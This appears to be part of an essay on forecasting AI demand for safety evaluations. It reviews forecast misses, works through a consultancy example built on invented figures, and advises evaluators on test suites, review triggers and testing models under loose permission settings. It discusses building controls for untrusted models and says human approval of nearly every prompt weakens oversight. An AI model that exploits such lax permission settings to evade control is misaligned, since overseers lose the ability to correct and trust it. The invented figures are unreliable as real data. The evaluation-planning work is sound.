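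Without them, we have to look for cases that only one factor can affect. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result by the time of the October review. If it holds, the survey's respondents misjudged only capability, since such proofs have few paying customers. Cotra's forecast was also only about capability. In January 2026 she predicted a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she already thought this much too conservative. Errors this large could explain the revenue misses even if forecasters judged demand correctly.

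*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, provides better evidence about demand. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Yet by Todd's figures, the scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Revenue was 1.7 times the scenario's figure even though progress was slower, so faster progress can't explain the error. The scenario seems to have underestimated what customers would pay for a given level of capability.

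This is only one comparison, and the average pace covers several kinds of prediction. Revenue may also have been more concentrated in one company than the scenario assumed. Capability in the formula should mean capability at the work customers pay for, which benchmarks may exaggerate. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that other work may not have seen the same speed-up. Todd's forecasts all depended on the same underlying trend, so several misses in the same direction are not independent pieces of evidence.

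### One estimate from start to finish

Every number in this example is invented. A small consultancy wants to know how much of its work needs a better model than it has, how much of that it would let the model do alone, and how much it would still hand over if it didn't trust the model. It measures work by the hours a skilled person would take.

The firm's AI logs contain 6,000 hours of work in a year, and the current model did 5,400 of them well enough, so observed coverage is 90 percent. Of the logged work, 5,000 hours were routine and 1,000 were harder. Timesheets show another 2,000 hours of harder work that staff did by hand. The model succeeded at 60 percent of the harder work staff gave it, and applying that rate to the work done by hand would lower coverage to about 83 percent. But when the firm tests the model on a random selection of the work done by hand, it succeeds at only 45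 percent.

The timesheets also contain 2,000 hours of large projects of a kind nobody has given to AI. The firm tries the model on 20 of these, all of similar length, and four results are good enough.

The firm also considers work it doesn't do at all. In a survey, staff say they would request 8,000 hours of this work a year from a better model. The firm then runs a month's trial in which human experts stand in for the model, and it charges each request to the requesting team's budget. Staff request work at a rate of only 2,000 hours a year. The firm has never thought this work worth doing by hand, so it counts each hour as 0.3 of an hour of existing work. The current model can do a quarter of the requested work.

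| Work | Hours wanted | Done well enough by the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, given to AI | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Harder, given to AI | 1,000 | 600 |
| Harder, done by hand | 2,000 | 900 |
| Large projects never given to AI | 2,000 | 400 |
| New work (2,000 hours, each counted as 0.3) | 600 | 150 |
| All | 10,600 | 6,850 |

Coverage is about 65 percent, and the remaining 3,750 hours of work need a better model. In a trial of different permission settings, managers let an agent run without step-by-step approval on 40 percent of comparable work. At that rate, they would do so for 1,500 of the 3,750 hours. The firm guesses that it would still hand over half of those 1,500 hours, or 750, if the model were untrusted. The three totals are 35, 14 and 7 percent of all the work the firm wants done.

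The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Hours needing a better model | Hours an untrusted model would do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on harder work done by hand | 45% | 30–60% | 3,450–4,050 | 690–810 |
| Success on large projects | 20% | 6–44% | 3,270–4,030 | 650–810 |
| New work requested | 2,000 hours | 500–6,000 | 3,410–4,650 | 680–930 |
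| Value of an hour of new work | 0.3 | 0.1–0.7 | 3,450–4,350 | 690–870 |
| Share the model would do alone | 40% | 20–60% | 3,750 | 380–1,130 |
| Share still handed over if the model is untrusted | 50% | 10–80% | 3,750 | 150–1,200 |

The amount of new work matters most for capability, while how people would react to a model that nobody can vouch for matters most for untrusted autonomy. That reaction is the only input the firm guessed, so the firm should test it before spending anything on better logs.

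The share of wanted work that needs a better model is 25 percent if every assumption is set to minimize it, and about 50 percent if every assumption is set to maximize it. Both extremes are unlikely, but even the lower one is well above the 10 percent estimated from the logs alone. A real firm's numbers might show no such gap.

The firm should publish the table with the answer and note what it had to leave out. METR did something similar in its assessment of Anthropic, which included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR also kept the right to disclose whether any finding depended heavily on redacted information.

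### Correcting twice, or only upwards

Forecasters who suspect a bias can easily correct for it more than once. If a correction stands in for missing data, they should drop it once they have the data. The consultancy already charged staff for their requests, so it shouldn't also halve the 2,000 hours to account for people overstating what they would pay. It tested the model on its own untidy projects, so it shouldn't lower the success rate again to account for benchmarks being too clean.

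Correcting in only one direction does more damage. Suppose the consultancy had made every correction that raised the need for a better model, but had skipped the trial, accepted the staff's figure of 8,000 hours and counted each as a full hour. It would have found 9,300 hours that needed a better model, about two and a half times its actual estimate. Forecasters and evaluators can guard against this by writing down every planned correction, with its expected direction, before looking at the results. If all the corrections point the same way, the list is probably incomplete. They can also apply the method to last year's data and check whether it would have predicted this year's use.

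Safety evaluators have a particular reason to prepare for the upper end of the range, because underestimating demand could leave them unprepared. They can do this without inflating the estimate itself. Suppose controls cost $1 million to build in advance, and doing without them would cost $20 million if people soon hand an untrusted model a lot of work. The controls are worth building if the chance of that is above 5 percent, even if the best guess is that it won't happen. An evaluator who also inflates the chance counts the cost of being unprepared twice and misleads anyone who uses the figure for another purpose.

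### What evaluators should change

An evaluator can first use the range to decide which tasks go into a test suite. Every suite should include some tasks that no current model can do, preferably ones that people want done, such as the consultancy's sixteen failed projects and the requests from its trial. Hard puzzles would also keep scores low, but a model that solved them might be no more useful to customers. When models start to pass these tasks, the evaluator should add harder ones and keep the old ones, so that scores from different years remain comparable.

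Some of the tasks in an evaluation suite should need judgement. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards such tasks in November but thinks much more work is needed. An evaluator may be able to include only a few, but a suite with none can't measure improvements in judgement.

Review dates should depend on capability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's recent trend suggests, they grow about tenfold between annual reviews. Waiting for use to rise is no safer, since use can jump once a model crosses a threshold. An evaluator could commit to a new review whenever a model passes a fifth of the reserved tasks in any one field, or doubles the time horizon of the last model reviewed. Developers' targets also help with planning. OpenAI says it has already built an automated research intern and aims to have an automated AI researcher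 by March 2028, so controls for such a researcher have to be ready before then, regardless of how customers use agents today.

Evaluators should also test models under the permissions that people grant. A model that is safe when someone reads every command may not be safe under a standing rule that lets it run any Python program, or with a user who approves 97 percent of prompts. The test should include common settings, weighted by how often people choose them, and a few looser ones that people might choose if the model were better. If a model is safe only under the default settings, the evaluator's report should give the share of sessions that use them.
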